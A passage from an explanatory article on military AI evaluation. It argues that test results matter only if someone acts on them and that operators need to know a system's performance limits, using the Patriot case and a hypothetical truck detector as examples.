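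The Patriot case also shows that testing alone isn't enough. According to the task force, the identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Another exercise would have added little. Test results help only if someone has the authority and time to act on them, and the "reliable" principle doesn't specify what must happen after a poor result.

The people who use these systems also have reason to want them tested. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops will have to decide when to use AI, which requires knowing a system's "operating boundaries". If an analyst knows that the truck detector finds 90 percent of trucks on sand and 30 percent in snow, they can rely on it for sand and search the video themselves when there is snow. Without those figures, they might rely on it in snow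 and miss most of the trucks, or not rely on it at all.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that shortening evaluation to meet a 30-day deadline can slow adoption, because operators learn to bypass systems they don't trust. In 2022, the Pentagon similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption.

This is plausible for targeting and other dangerous work, but the evidence so far is mixed. The Department reported 1.5 million users of commercial AI tools by June 2026 without publishing test results for most uses of them. People are evidently willing to let a chatbot draft a memo before anyone has measured its error rate, since they can read the draft and correct it. A commander who has half an hour to approve a strike can't check a target list that way, and so has more reason to ask how the software performed in trials.
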